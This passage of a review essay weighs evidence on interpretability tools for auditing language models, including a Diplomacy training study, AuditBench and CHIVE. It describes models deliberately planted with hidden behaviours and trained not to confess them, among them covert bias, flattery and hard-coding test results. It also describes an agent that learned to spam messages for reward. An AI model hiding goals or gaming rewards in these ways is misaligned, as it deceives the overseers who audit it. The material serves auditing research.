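Several of these qualities came apart when Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured them on hypotheses about a single training run. The team trained a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory, negotiate in writing and sometimes betray each other. They wanted to know how the model's behaviour changed over 25 rounds of training. Their hypotheses took forms such as "the agent issues more ultimatums as training progresses", and came from three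 sources:

- Single features. A second model, Gemma 3, read the transcripts, and an SAE turned its activations into about 262,000 features. The team looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training, and a language model described what each one meant.
- Grouped features. A language model discarded the features it had rated below 3 out of 5 for interest, then merged those with similar meanings. Features for Napoleon, aristocratic titles and empires, for example, became a hypothesis that the agent increasingly plays an emperor.
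- Summaries. One language model condensed each game of about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then condensed all the summaries from a round of training in the same way. Another read the results and proposed hypotheses.

The SAE features come from the model that read the transcripts, not the model that played. The study is therefore evidence about using SAEs to search text. It can't show whether examining the playing model's internals would have helped.

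In the first of three tests, three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses, each shown with three examples, without knowing which source had produced them. They answered two yes-or-no questions adapted from Movva and colleagues. One was about clarity: "Can you easily and unambiguously apply this hypothesis to new examples?" The other was about perceived helpfulness: "Is this a hypothesis you would want to and could explore further?"

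In the second test, LLM judges saw two extracts of 250 tokens, one from the first five rounds of training and one from the last five, and judged their order. They did this once without a hypothesis and once with one. The third test gave a similar task to 32 volunteers, using 18 of the hypotheses. Both tests measure predictive usefulness by how much seeing the hypothesis improves accuracy.

| | Summaries | Grouped features | Single features |
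|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: clear | 86% | 83% | 72% |
| Experts: helpful | 90% | 85% | 63% |
| LLM judges: significant improvement | 3 of 14 (21%) | 26 of 29 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Volunteers: hypotheses with positive uplift | 1 of 6 | 7 of 12 | not tested |
| Volunteers: average uplift | −16.5 points | +9.1 points | not tested |

The averages in the last row give each hypothesis equal weight. The experts rated the summaries highest, but the summaries did worst with the LLM judges and lowered the volunteers' accuracy on average. The experts rated summaries only slightly higher than grouped features, though, and with 14 hypotheses and three raters, one changed answer moves the summaries' score by 2.4 points. The disagreement is clearer for single features, which the experts rated lowest but which did twice as well as summaries with the LLM judges.

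The experts' instructions may have contributed. The example of a helpful hypothesis in them was that the agent increasingly uses "strategic deception to mislead opponents about intentions". One of the summary hypotheses, that the agent increasingly offers peace just before attacking, is almost the same. Volunteers given that hypothesis picked the later extract only 25% of the time.

A hypothesis like that may still be true. It describes a plan that unfolds over several moves, but each extract was only 250 tokens, about half a percent of a game. Nobody could tell from such an extract whether an agent kept its promise or, as in another summary hypothesis, avoided early elimination. Yan, Yu and colleagues also expect short extracts to hurt the summary hypotheses most. So part of the ranking reflects extract length, and an engineer who could read whole games might rank the sources differently.

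Grouping features seems to have helped for a reason other than removing dull ones. When the team removed the dull features but left the rest ungrouped, more of the remaining features were significant, but still fewer than among the groups. When the team grouped features without removing any, the groups did about as well as before.

### McNemar's test

The LLM judges answered about the same pairs of extracts twice, so the natural comparison is within each pair. McNemar's test does this by counting only the pairs where the hypothesis changed the result. Here is an invented example with 50 pairs:

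| | Right with the hypothesis | Wrong with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong without it | 16 | 10 |

Accuracy rises from 24 of 50 to 36 of 50, so the uplift is (16 − 4)/50, or 24 percentage points. The other 30 pairs had the same result both times and carry no information about a change. If the hypothesis made no difference, each of the 20 changed pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4:

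*p* = 2 × Pr[at least 16 heads in 20 tosses] ≈ 0.012

If 26 pairs changed for the better and 14 for the worse, the uplift would again be 24 points, but *p* would be about 0.08. For the same uplift, a hypothesis that helps on many pairs and misleads on many others gives weaker evidence than one that mostly helps.

The published *p*-values don't fit the description of the experiment. The paper reports testing each hypothesis on 50 pairs. For a single feature, about words such as "alliance" and "cooperation", it reports an uplift of 35 points with *p* = 0.071. With 50 pairs, an uplift that large can't have a *p*-value much above 0.02, even if the result changed on nearly every pair. Pooling the answers of three judges, as the team did, would make the maximum *p*-value far smaller.

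Some tests may have used fewer pairs, since the results include uplifts of 35.0%, 14.3% and 12.5%, which are impossible with exactly 50 pairs or 150 pooled answers. The team may also have corrected the *p*-values for the number of tests. That would explain why hypotheses with different uplifts share the values 0.653 and 0.749, but the paper doesn't mention a correction. It also doesn't explain why none of the single features or summaries in its list of results is significant, when 9 features and 3 summaries were supposed to have passed.

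A grouped hypothesis about switching to foreign languages had an uplift of 34 points and *p* < 0.0001, while the single feature with 35 points counted as a failure. If the single features and summaries had fewer pairs, they were less likely to reach significance, and the headline gap between 90%, 45% and 21% partly reflects differences in the amount of data. Comparing average uplifts with confidence intervals would have been fairer.

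Pooling the judges' answers also probably makes the smallest *p*-values too small. McNemar's test treats every answer as independent, but three judges reading the same extracts with the same hint will often give the same answer for the same reason. Fifty pairs with three judges therefore provide less information than 150 independent pairs.

### Choosing extracts that fit the hypothesis

The bigger problem is how the team chose the extracts. To test a hypothesis that a behaviour increases, they took the later extract from places where the relevant feature was active and the earlier one at random. A judge could then succeed by picking whichever extract showed the behaviour, even if the behaviour had not become more common.

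Suppose that a share *q*<sub>early</sub> of early extracts and a share *q*<sub>late</sub> of late ones mention Napoleon. A judge who has been told that Napoleon becomes more common picks the extract that mentions him, and guesses if both do or neither does. Then

accuracy with two random extracts = ½ + (*q*<sub>late</sub> − *q*<sub>early</sub>)/2

accuracy with a selected late extract = 1 − *q*<sub>early</sub>/2

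The second formula doesn't contain *q*<sub>late</sub> at all, so the trend has dropped out of the test:

| Share of extracts mentioning Napoleon | Two random extracts | Selected late extract |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5% to 15% | 55% | 97.5% |
| Stays at 5% | 50% | 97.5% |
| Falls from 15% to 5% | 45% | 92.5% |

With a selected extract, the judge does nearly as well when the hypothesis has the trend backwards. The test therefore measures something closer to clarity and specificity than to truth, mainly whether a reader can recognise the behaviour from its description and whether the behaviour is rare enough in early extracts to stand out.

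In reply, the team compared the two methods. With selected extracts, the average uplift was 8.3 points for summaries and 8.0 for single features. With two random extracts, it was 8.3 for summaries and 7.0 for single features. They concluded that the uplift is about the same either way. They preferred selected extracts because random ones need much larger samples and because the volunteers also had to see relevant examples.

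This is somewhat reassuring about summaries and single features, although the averages have no error bars. The comparison leaves out grouped features, which produced the impressive results, so the question remains open for them. The reported uplift for the imperial persona was 46.8 points. By the first formula, with random extracts and a baseline of 50%, an uplift that large would require the behaviour to appear in at least 94% of late extracts and almost no early ones. Selection seems very likely to account for much of that uplift.

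Most of the trends are probably still real in this training run, because the team picked the features for their correlation with training. The team also counted related keywords and compared the agent's messages with the features' descriptions, and both measures agreed well with the features' activity. That agreement is better evidence for the trends than the judges' success. A second successful run would show whether the trends hold beyond this one.

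### Why agreement between judges is not truth

Without a hypothesis, the three judges hardly agreed on which extract came later. With one, they agreed fairly well. The team reports this as Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement between judges with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three judges' kappa rose from 0.04 to 0.61 when they saw the hypothesis, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. All three then gave the same answer on 71% of pairs, compared with 25% if they had guessed at random. When all three agreed, they were right 97% of the time.

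The team takes this agreement as a sign that the hypothesis gives the judges a shared signal and doesn't just amplify the quirks of individual models. That seems right, but it is limited evidence because any clear instruction would produce agreement. Judges who were told that longer words come later in training would start to agree with each other whether or not it was true. In the case where mentions of Napoleon stay at 5%, all three judges would pick the extract that mentions Napoleon, and they would be right because of how the extracts were selected. The 97% has the same weakness as the uplifts, since it comes from the same selected extracts.

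High agreement is still worth reporting as evidence of clarity. A vague hypothesis would have left the judges to their separate guesses.

### About eight answers per hypothesis

The results from volunteers matter most for whether hypotheses help people, but they are also the least certain. Each volunteer answered up to ten questions, five without a hypothesis and five with one on the same extracts. The 277 responses cover both conditions, so volunteers saw each hypothesis in only about eight of them. The reported accuracies of 0.89 and 0.71, for example, would result from 8 of 9 and 5 of 7 correct answers.

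| Hypothesis shown | Source | Accuracy | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims territory with words such as "my" and "your" | Grouped features | 100% | +52 |
| Focuses more on attacking Germany | Summary | 89% | +41 |
| Plays an emperor | Grouped features | 83% | +35 |
| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts | Grouped features | 33% | −15 |
| Uses foreign languages | Grouped features | 20% | −28 |
| Struggles less with the tool for submitting orders | Summary | 0% | −48 |

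Accuracy minus uplift is about 48% for every hypothesis in the study, so the team seems to have used one overall baseline, although it had collected answers without a hypothesis on each set of extracts. A hypothesis would therefore look useful if its five pairs happened to be easy. The paper describes a McNemar test for this study too, but gives no *p*-values for individual hypotheses.

Someone guessing at random gets at least six of eight answers right about 14% of the time. Among 18 useless hypotheses, two or three would reach an accuracy of 75% or higher by luck, and as many would fall to 25% or lower. The study found five at 75% or higher and six at 25% or lower. So some hypotheses probably helped or misled people, but there are too few data to tell which. Each hypothesis also had only five pairs of extracts, so one unusual pair could have affected several people's answers.

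The foreign-language hypothesis had an uplift of 34 points with the LLM judges and −28 with people. The team explains that several of the pairs shown to volunteers contained no foreign language. Those volunteers had been told to look for something that wasn't there, which isn't a fair test of the hypothesis, but an engineer reading extracts at random would have the same problem.

Some hypotheses may also have confused people because they described a decrease. Only three of the 18 hypotheses describe something that decreases over training, and all three reduced accuracy, to 25%, 20% and 0%. The question was which extract came later, so a reader who noticed an agent struggling with a tool had to choose the other extract. People may have chosen the extract with the struggling agent instead, in which case the hypotheses described the behaviour clearly but left readers confused about which extract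 to pick. Asking about the earlier extract in half of the questions would have tested this.

According to the paper's abstract, even interesting and seemingly helpful features "may be worse than useless to humans". The study supports the weaker claim that perceived helpfulness is a poor substitute for testing usefulness, but it can't establish that any particular hypothesis did harm.

### Hypotheses as advice

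The team also tried using hypotheses to improve play. They gave an untrained Qwen model playing France a prompt with ten behaviours to imitate, each with three examples. Its average score was 43.65 with the prompt and 38.20 without it, an increase of 14.2%. The paper reports ten games per condition and *p* = 0.006. But if the reported spreads are standard deviations, ten games per condition would give a *p*-value between 0.05 and 0.07. The published statistic matches twenty games per condition.

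The prompt included formal non-aggression pacts and risk-taking, although the corresponding hypotheses had lowered the volunteers' accuracy. Both results can hold, because a behaviour can win games without being easy to spot in a short extract. But the model received all ten behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. It also had no placebo prompt of similar length with unrelated advice.

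A feature that responded to duplicate messages helped with debugging more directly. The training reward included 0.02 points for each message, so the agent had learnt to send the same one repeatedly. While looking into this, the team noticed that the agent had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A text search confirmed both habits. The hypothesis that a rewarded bad habit had spread to a similar, unrewarded action is specific and was new to the people who ran the training. However, none of the 18 hypotheses shown to volunteers was about duplicates.

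## AI agents in place of human investigators

The Diplomacy study had too few volunteers for firm conclusions, and audits of whole models by people are even rarer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises one from 2025 in which four teams used auditing tools to look for an objective that researchers had planted in a model. The teams did not know what the objective was, and three of them found it. The same people cannot repeat that audit because they now know the answer, so comparing a dozen tools this way would require new auditors for each tool.

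An AI agent can start each investigation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat an experiment without having to find new people, as they would with human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues, who ran more than 11,000 investigations, discarded their first results because a bug in the training data had taught some of their models to continue after an answer and make up the user's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment.

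### Does a tool that helps an agent help a person?

Agents can stand in for people only if a tool that helps an agent also helps a person. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, found support for this premise in three tasks. Their agents were ordinary machine-learning models, not language models. For each kind of explanation, the team trained an agent on labeled examples, measured its accuracy on new ones, and compared the results with those of people given the same kind of information. In the task closest to debugging, the agent or person had to decide whether a model's training data contained an error. The error, when present, replaced the real age with the average age, 38, for 10% of the people earning over $50,000.

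| Information given | Trained agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| GAM | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 76% | 48% |
| The model's predictions only | 67% | 41% |

SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and a GAM is a model simple enough to show those contributions directly. In one task, SHAP and GAM clearly helped both the agent and the people, while LIME made no significant difference to people. In the other two tasks, LIME was the best explanation for both the agent and the people.

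However, the agents were far more accurate than people throughout, and small differences in their results did not carry over to people. In one task, agents did about 5 points better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did about 7 points worse, though both gaps could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues warn against treating an agent's accuracy with a tool as a measure of the tool's usefulness to a person.

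The agent's accuracy measures how much of the answer the explanation contains. If an agent fails after 1,000 labelled examples, people who have practised on 15 will probably fail too, unless they know something the agent doesn't. But people may be unable to use an explanation even when the agent succeeds with it. Such agents are therefore better for ruling out tools than for identifying ones that help people, and the team recommends using them to screen explanations before a human study.

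Language-model agents don't get this kind of training, so researchers have to check them separately. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven language models as the participants and reproduced most of its conclusions. How closely the models matched people varied with the model and settings such as memory.

Hong and Roth (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. A language model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People and LLM judges then predicted its answers to altered versions of the questions, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The explanations raised a weaker LLM judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. For 28 people, accuracy rose from 61.4%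 to 63.4%, while average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.21 to 4.38. One person abandoned a correct prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a comparison that was persuasive but irrelevant to the model's next answer.

The two sets of gains are not strictly comparable, because people saw only GPT-4's explanations, on a subset of the questions. The judges also seem to have been free to decline to answer, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often with explanations. (On one type of question, the weaker judge scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing.) But a judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance for yes-or-no answers.

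The benefit also depends on how capable the reader already is. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other language models. Weaker models predicted the behaviour better with the explanations, while stronger models did worse because the explanations were specific and confidently worded but often wrong. Testing with an agent can also miss a benefit to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) proposes that language models rely mostly on what they already know about a task, and that explanations change their predictions less. The clearest gains came where the answers were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Someone new to the task might have learnt more from the same explanation.

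Language models standing in for people also behave differently from them in tasks that don't involve explanations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same tasks, and found the models more uniform and more cooperative. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to test explanations on a large scale, treats the results as an approximation and a reason to invest in studies with people. That also seems the right way to treat results from the two large agent experiments on tools that read a language model's internals.

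### The AuditBench experiment

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

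They planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked directly, so the team trained them not to, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used conversations with the confessions edited out. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) used both the edited conversations and the original confessions, which served as examples of what to avoid, and produced models that confessed less. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

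The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, it submitted ten predictions. An investigation succeeded if an LLM judge found the planted behaviour in any of the ten, which is a generous rule. The team ran 16 investigations for each model and set-up, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs. Those runs cover only 14 behaviours, so the rate is less precise than 896 independent runs would make it.

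| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of an automatic audit | 30.9% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. In the batched versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the responses.

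The techniques made no difference when the agent used them one prompt at a time, so the improvement of 16 to 22.5 points came from the batches. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from reading more text. Tool output didn't count towards the agent's budget, so an agent with batches could see many more responses than one that wrote each prompt itself. None of the set-ups offered batches of ordinary chat prompts, which would have been the natural comparison.

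Text completion also did best when the planting method suited it. On models trained with documents, its batched version succeeded 86.6% of the time after SFT and 82.6% after KTO, presumably because a model trained on documents about itself tends to write more of them. A model with a natural failure may not have been trained on such documents.

### Tools that read or change internals

Five of the extra tools worked on PRISM-4's internals. An SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle read its activations. The other two steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it wrote. One vector came from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and the other from the difference between openings that draw out a confession and harmless ones. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the model.

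| Behaviour planted with | Confessions suppressed with | Average success with the five tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Demonstrations | SFT | Less than 1 point different |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Averaged over all four groups, the five tools made almost no difference, in large part because agents with honesty steering succeeded only 22.3% of the time. The other four tools averaged about 3 percentage points above chat alone, and the activation oracle and confession steering did best. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group. On the hardest models, which combined demonstrations with KTO, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best was only 2.1 percentage points better.

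Some tools had large effects on individual behaviours that the averages do not show. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. On the version planted with documents and trained with SFT, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE, where features about AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. The activation oracle raised the count to 14, but batched prefilling and batched text completion each raised it to 15, so finding the behaviour did not require looking inside the model. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that work on internals helped. Batched user sampling helped because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one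 version and 14 of 16 on another.

The three tools that read activations gave the agent a prepared report on 50 fixed prompts. The agent couldn't run them on a conversation it found suspicious, which is probably the first thing a person would want to do. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about tools that let an investigator choose the inputs.

### Why informative tools didn't help the agent

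Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without having an agent investigate. In one test, they put a tool's output into a single prompt and asked Haiku for ten predictions. In another, a stronger model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in these tests but didn't help the investigating agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and proposes three reasons for it.

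Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. The batched version of text completion reliably exposed some of the behaviours planted with documents, but agents that had to write their own prompts found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often used it to start an answer with words the model would probably have written anyway.

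Noisy output can also distract an agent from a search that would have worked. The automatic audit in the first table came from Petri, a program that tests a model in many invented scenarios, most of them about high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned PRISM-4 about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with a model that agrees with users who are wrong. Agents found that behavior in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But for a model that puts animal welfare first, successful runs fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Honesty steering caused a similar problem by making models report faults they didn't have.

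The third reason is that an agent can have the evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Its SAE output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this kind of cheating. Another model becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this change, but agents mistook it for flattery.

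The evidence is stronger for the first of these reasons than for the other two. Batching removes the need to write good prompts, and success rises, which is close to an experimental test of the first reason. For the other two, the team relies mostly on examples and counts of what the agents did. Making an agent write down its hypotheses before it sees any tool output would test the second reason, and giving it a shortlist that includes the right answer would test the third.

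People share some of these weaknesses. The students in Parnin and Orso's study often reached the faulty line without recognising it, and Johnson and colleagues' participants trusted descriptions that happened to fit the images they saw. But a programmer might well infer cheating from a feature about test formats. The gap could be narrower for experts, or for stronger agents, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest. AuditBench had no human investigators, so it can't show whether the gap is narrower for people.

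### Predicting the effect of an edit

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a test of similar tools on natural behaviours. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), produced the investigation of Gemma's parameter names. It generates such investigations in bulk for about $1.90 each, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

In the test, a second agent, the predictor, sees one conversation and a claim that a particular edit to the prompt would change how often a behaviour occurs, and it estimates the probability that the claim is true. As defined earlier, a claim is true if the edit changes the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changes the rate by at most 15. The false claims are plausible, because each comes from an edit that the investigator thought worth trying. In the baseline condition, the predictor has only the conversation.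 In the others, it can also call one tool up to five times, either asking an activation oracle about a stretch of text or choosing up to 32 positions at which to see NLA descriptions or SAE features.

The main score is the AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC that Movva and colleagues used for speeches. It is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

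AUROC = Pr[*p*(true) > *p*(false)] + ½ Pr[*p*(true) = *p*(false)]

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. If two true claims get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 and two false ones get 0.5 and 0.2, the true claim ranks higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Lowering all four probabilities by 0.1 would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

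These are the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models as the predictor:

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE. With Opus as the predictor, the team also varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions from 16 to 64. The change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was the same when the team studied a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, instead of Gemma. The team also had Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight, but none of its changes helped.

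The predictor did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and more than 80% of these changes were towards "this edit will make no difference". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The NLA therefore mostly made Opus more cautious about every claim and did little to help it tell true claims from false ones.

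The descriptions helped in some cases. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the NLA descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so the predictor lowered its probability that the edit would work from 0.50 to 0.25, and the edit made no difference. In another case, the predictor moved in the wrong direction. A user asked for a script introduction about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected", and Gemma wrote about secret charity work. The description at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and the predictor lowered its probability that replacing "crew" with "fans" would remove the charity work from 0.34 to 0.20, but the replacement did remove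 it.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for weaker hints in the NLA output, since it almost never stated a cause outright. They found at least one hint supporting the claim for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The hints were therefore somewhat informative, but the predictor could apparently get the same information from the conversation, since adding the hints to its predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

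### How much the null result covers

The team lists several limits. The predictor had read-only access because editing the prompt or changing the activations would amount to running the experiment or something close to it. This excludes steering and similar methods. The best achievable score is also unknown. Some effects may be unpredictable to anyone who hasn't tried the edit, so an AUROC of 0.81 could leave a lot of room for improvement or very little. All three tools read activations, and a tool that traces how the model's weights combine activations might find causal links that these miss.

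The task is also a proxy, because anyone who can run the edit doesn't need to predict its effect. The team argues that the questions for which people most need interpretability tools have no known answers to score against. They therefore chose questions of a similar form that do have answers, and they regard failure on these as a bad sign for the harder ones.

That inference seems reasonable for causes in the prompt. But CHIVE contains only such causes, and the predictor without tools can read them. A tool can add more when the cause is in the training data, as it was for Claude's replies in Russian. The result is good evidence that these three tools add little to a strong model's careful reading of the prompt, but much weaker evidence about causes that nobody could find by reading it.

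In AuditBench, tools that work on internals helped on average with models trained on documents and SFT, but made no difference or did slight harm on the other three groups. Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with audits of planted failures in which such tools clearly helped, and they count AuditBench among those audits. AuditBench's figures only partly support this, so the two experiments disagree less than the contrast suggests.

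### Generating and choosing hypotheses

A defender of the tools could object that CHIVE tests the wrong skill. The predictor is given a hypothesis and judges whether it is right, which tests the ability to choose among hypotheses. An investigator first has to generate one, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for that. On this view, output that is too unreliable to test a hypothesis may still suggest one that nobody had considered.

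Karvonen and colleagues replied with a test in which two older Claude models guessed causes from descriptions of the behaviour alone. The test covered all four case studies in the NLA paper, and both models' training data ended before that paper appeared. The table shows how often, in ten attempts, a model's first guess, or one of its first three, was the cause found with the NLA.

| Behaviour | Cause found with the NLA | Opus 4.1: first / top three | Opus 4.5: first / top three |
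|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Half-translated training data | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Gives the right answer when a calculator returns a wrong one | It had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It had a rhyme in mind before starting the second line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Keeps repeating a wrong answer that its reasoning contradicts | It had memorised a wrong solution | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

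The guesses are impressive, but the test has weaknesses. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have hinted at them through the details they chose. The training dates rule out memory of the NLA paper but not of earlier work on similar behaviour. The four published cases are also a small, selected sample. Still, they were the NLA paper's own examples of successful debugging, and in every one the hypothesis could be reached without the tool.

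From this and their own experience, Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always produce an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the hard part is telling which guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, write that verifying a hypothesis is easy and generating the right one is hard. Both can be correct, because their investigators start with different information. CHIVE's predictor is given the behaviour and has to find only its cause, while AuditBench's agent has to find what PRISM-4 does wrong among everything a model might do. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be useful for that kind of search, and for scanning large numbers of conversations for something odd.

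The value of a good guess also depends on how much time and money it takes to check. The investigation stage of CHIVE costs about $0.96 for 10 to 15 experiments, so trying 100 edits would cost perhaps $10, plus the cost of running the model. At that price, an engineer can try every guess. Searching a training set for half-translated prompts takes longer, and retraining a model to test an idea can cost far more. In those cases, a tool that reduced 100 guesses to five would be valuable even if it produced no new ones.

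Present NLAs don't look well suited to that job. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether their descriptions could identify the true account of an activation among rivals. The descriptions identified it in all 320 comparisons when the rivals were accounts of other activations, but in only 56% to 64% when the rivals were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four claims changed to be false. Chance is 50%. An investigator choosing between two plausible explanations of one failure faces the second kind of comparison. Better versions may do more. Bazzani and Mossing extended NLAs to combine information from several layers and positions and to make fewer false claims, and they report improvement on their auditing tasks, which include catching a silent fabrication.

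*Position* (2025) argues that SAEs have an advantage as sources of hypotheses when an investigator doesn't know which concept to look for, because they can list candidates that meet some condition, such as predicting an outcome or distinguishing two versions of a model. When the concept is known, it argues, many other methods work just as well. The finding about food poisoning in restaurant reviews and the feature for duplicate messages in the Diplomacy project are both results of the first kind, where the concept wasn't known in advance.

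These cases show that an SAE can suggest something true and new to its users, but not that the SAE was needed, since a language model reading the same texts might have suggested it too. When Kempf and colleagues compared the two approaches to finding differences between models, the method that used only language models was competitive. A fairer trial of the tools would use natural failures whose causes language models have repeatedly guessed wrong. CHIVE could help collect them, because its investigators record every hypothesis they try and reject.

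## How automated graders score hypotheses

AuditBench's agents produced far more predictions than a few experts could read. Experiments of this size therefore rely on an automated grader, usually an LLM judge. The grader's mistakes can distort the measured benefit of a tool, especially when they are more common in one arm of the experiment than in the other.

### Three grading tasks

| Task | What the grader receives | Question | Output |
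|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | A hypothesis and the known answer | Do the two agree? | Yes or no |
| Rating | A hypothesis, the evidence and a scoring guide | How well does the evidence support it? | A mark, often from 1 to 5 |
| Fitting new examples | A hypothesis and examples its author never saw | Which examples fit? | A list of examples |

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe SAE features and graded its descriptions by matching them to existing labels. They added a feature's direction to the model's activations and had the model complete a sentence with a short description. A second language model compared that description with the feature's label on Neuronpedia, a public database. It answered yes if the two were synonymous, overlapped strongly or had a strong direct association, or if one was broader than the other. It answered no only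 if they were meaningfully unrelated. The best version of the trained model matched between 52% and 81% of the labels, depending on the test set, compared with 1% to 3% before training, so the rule does reject many descriptions.

Some leniency makes sense when grading short labels. For example, one feature was consistently most active on the word "forever". Its existing label described lasting, enduring and eternal states, while the trained model wrote "forever". A strict grader might have marked the trained model's answer wrong, even though it was more exact.

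A rule that accepts hypotheses broader or narrower than the known answer would be much too generous for debugging. Suppose the known answer is that the names `max` and `min` together cause most of Gemma's errors with `randomNum`. "Gemma misreads the code" is broader and "the name `max` causes the error" is narrower, so both should pass, although the first suggests no repair and the second names only half of the trigger. A grader for debugging needs a list of what the hypothesis must name, such as the symptom and the whole trigger. The number of attempts allowed also affects the score. AuditBench counted a success if its match classifier found the planted behaviour in any one of an agent's ten predictions.

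Matching also depends on the known answer being correct. When Meng and colleagues inspected 200 features by hand, they found no coherent pattern in the strongest examples for 155 of them. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label, so just 11.5% of the sample was usable as known answers. They filtered the labels with the same language model that later graded the matches, then checked 50 of the remaining pairs themselves. They state that agreement with a label does not establish that a description is correct.

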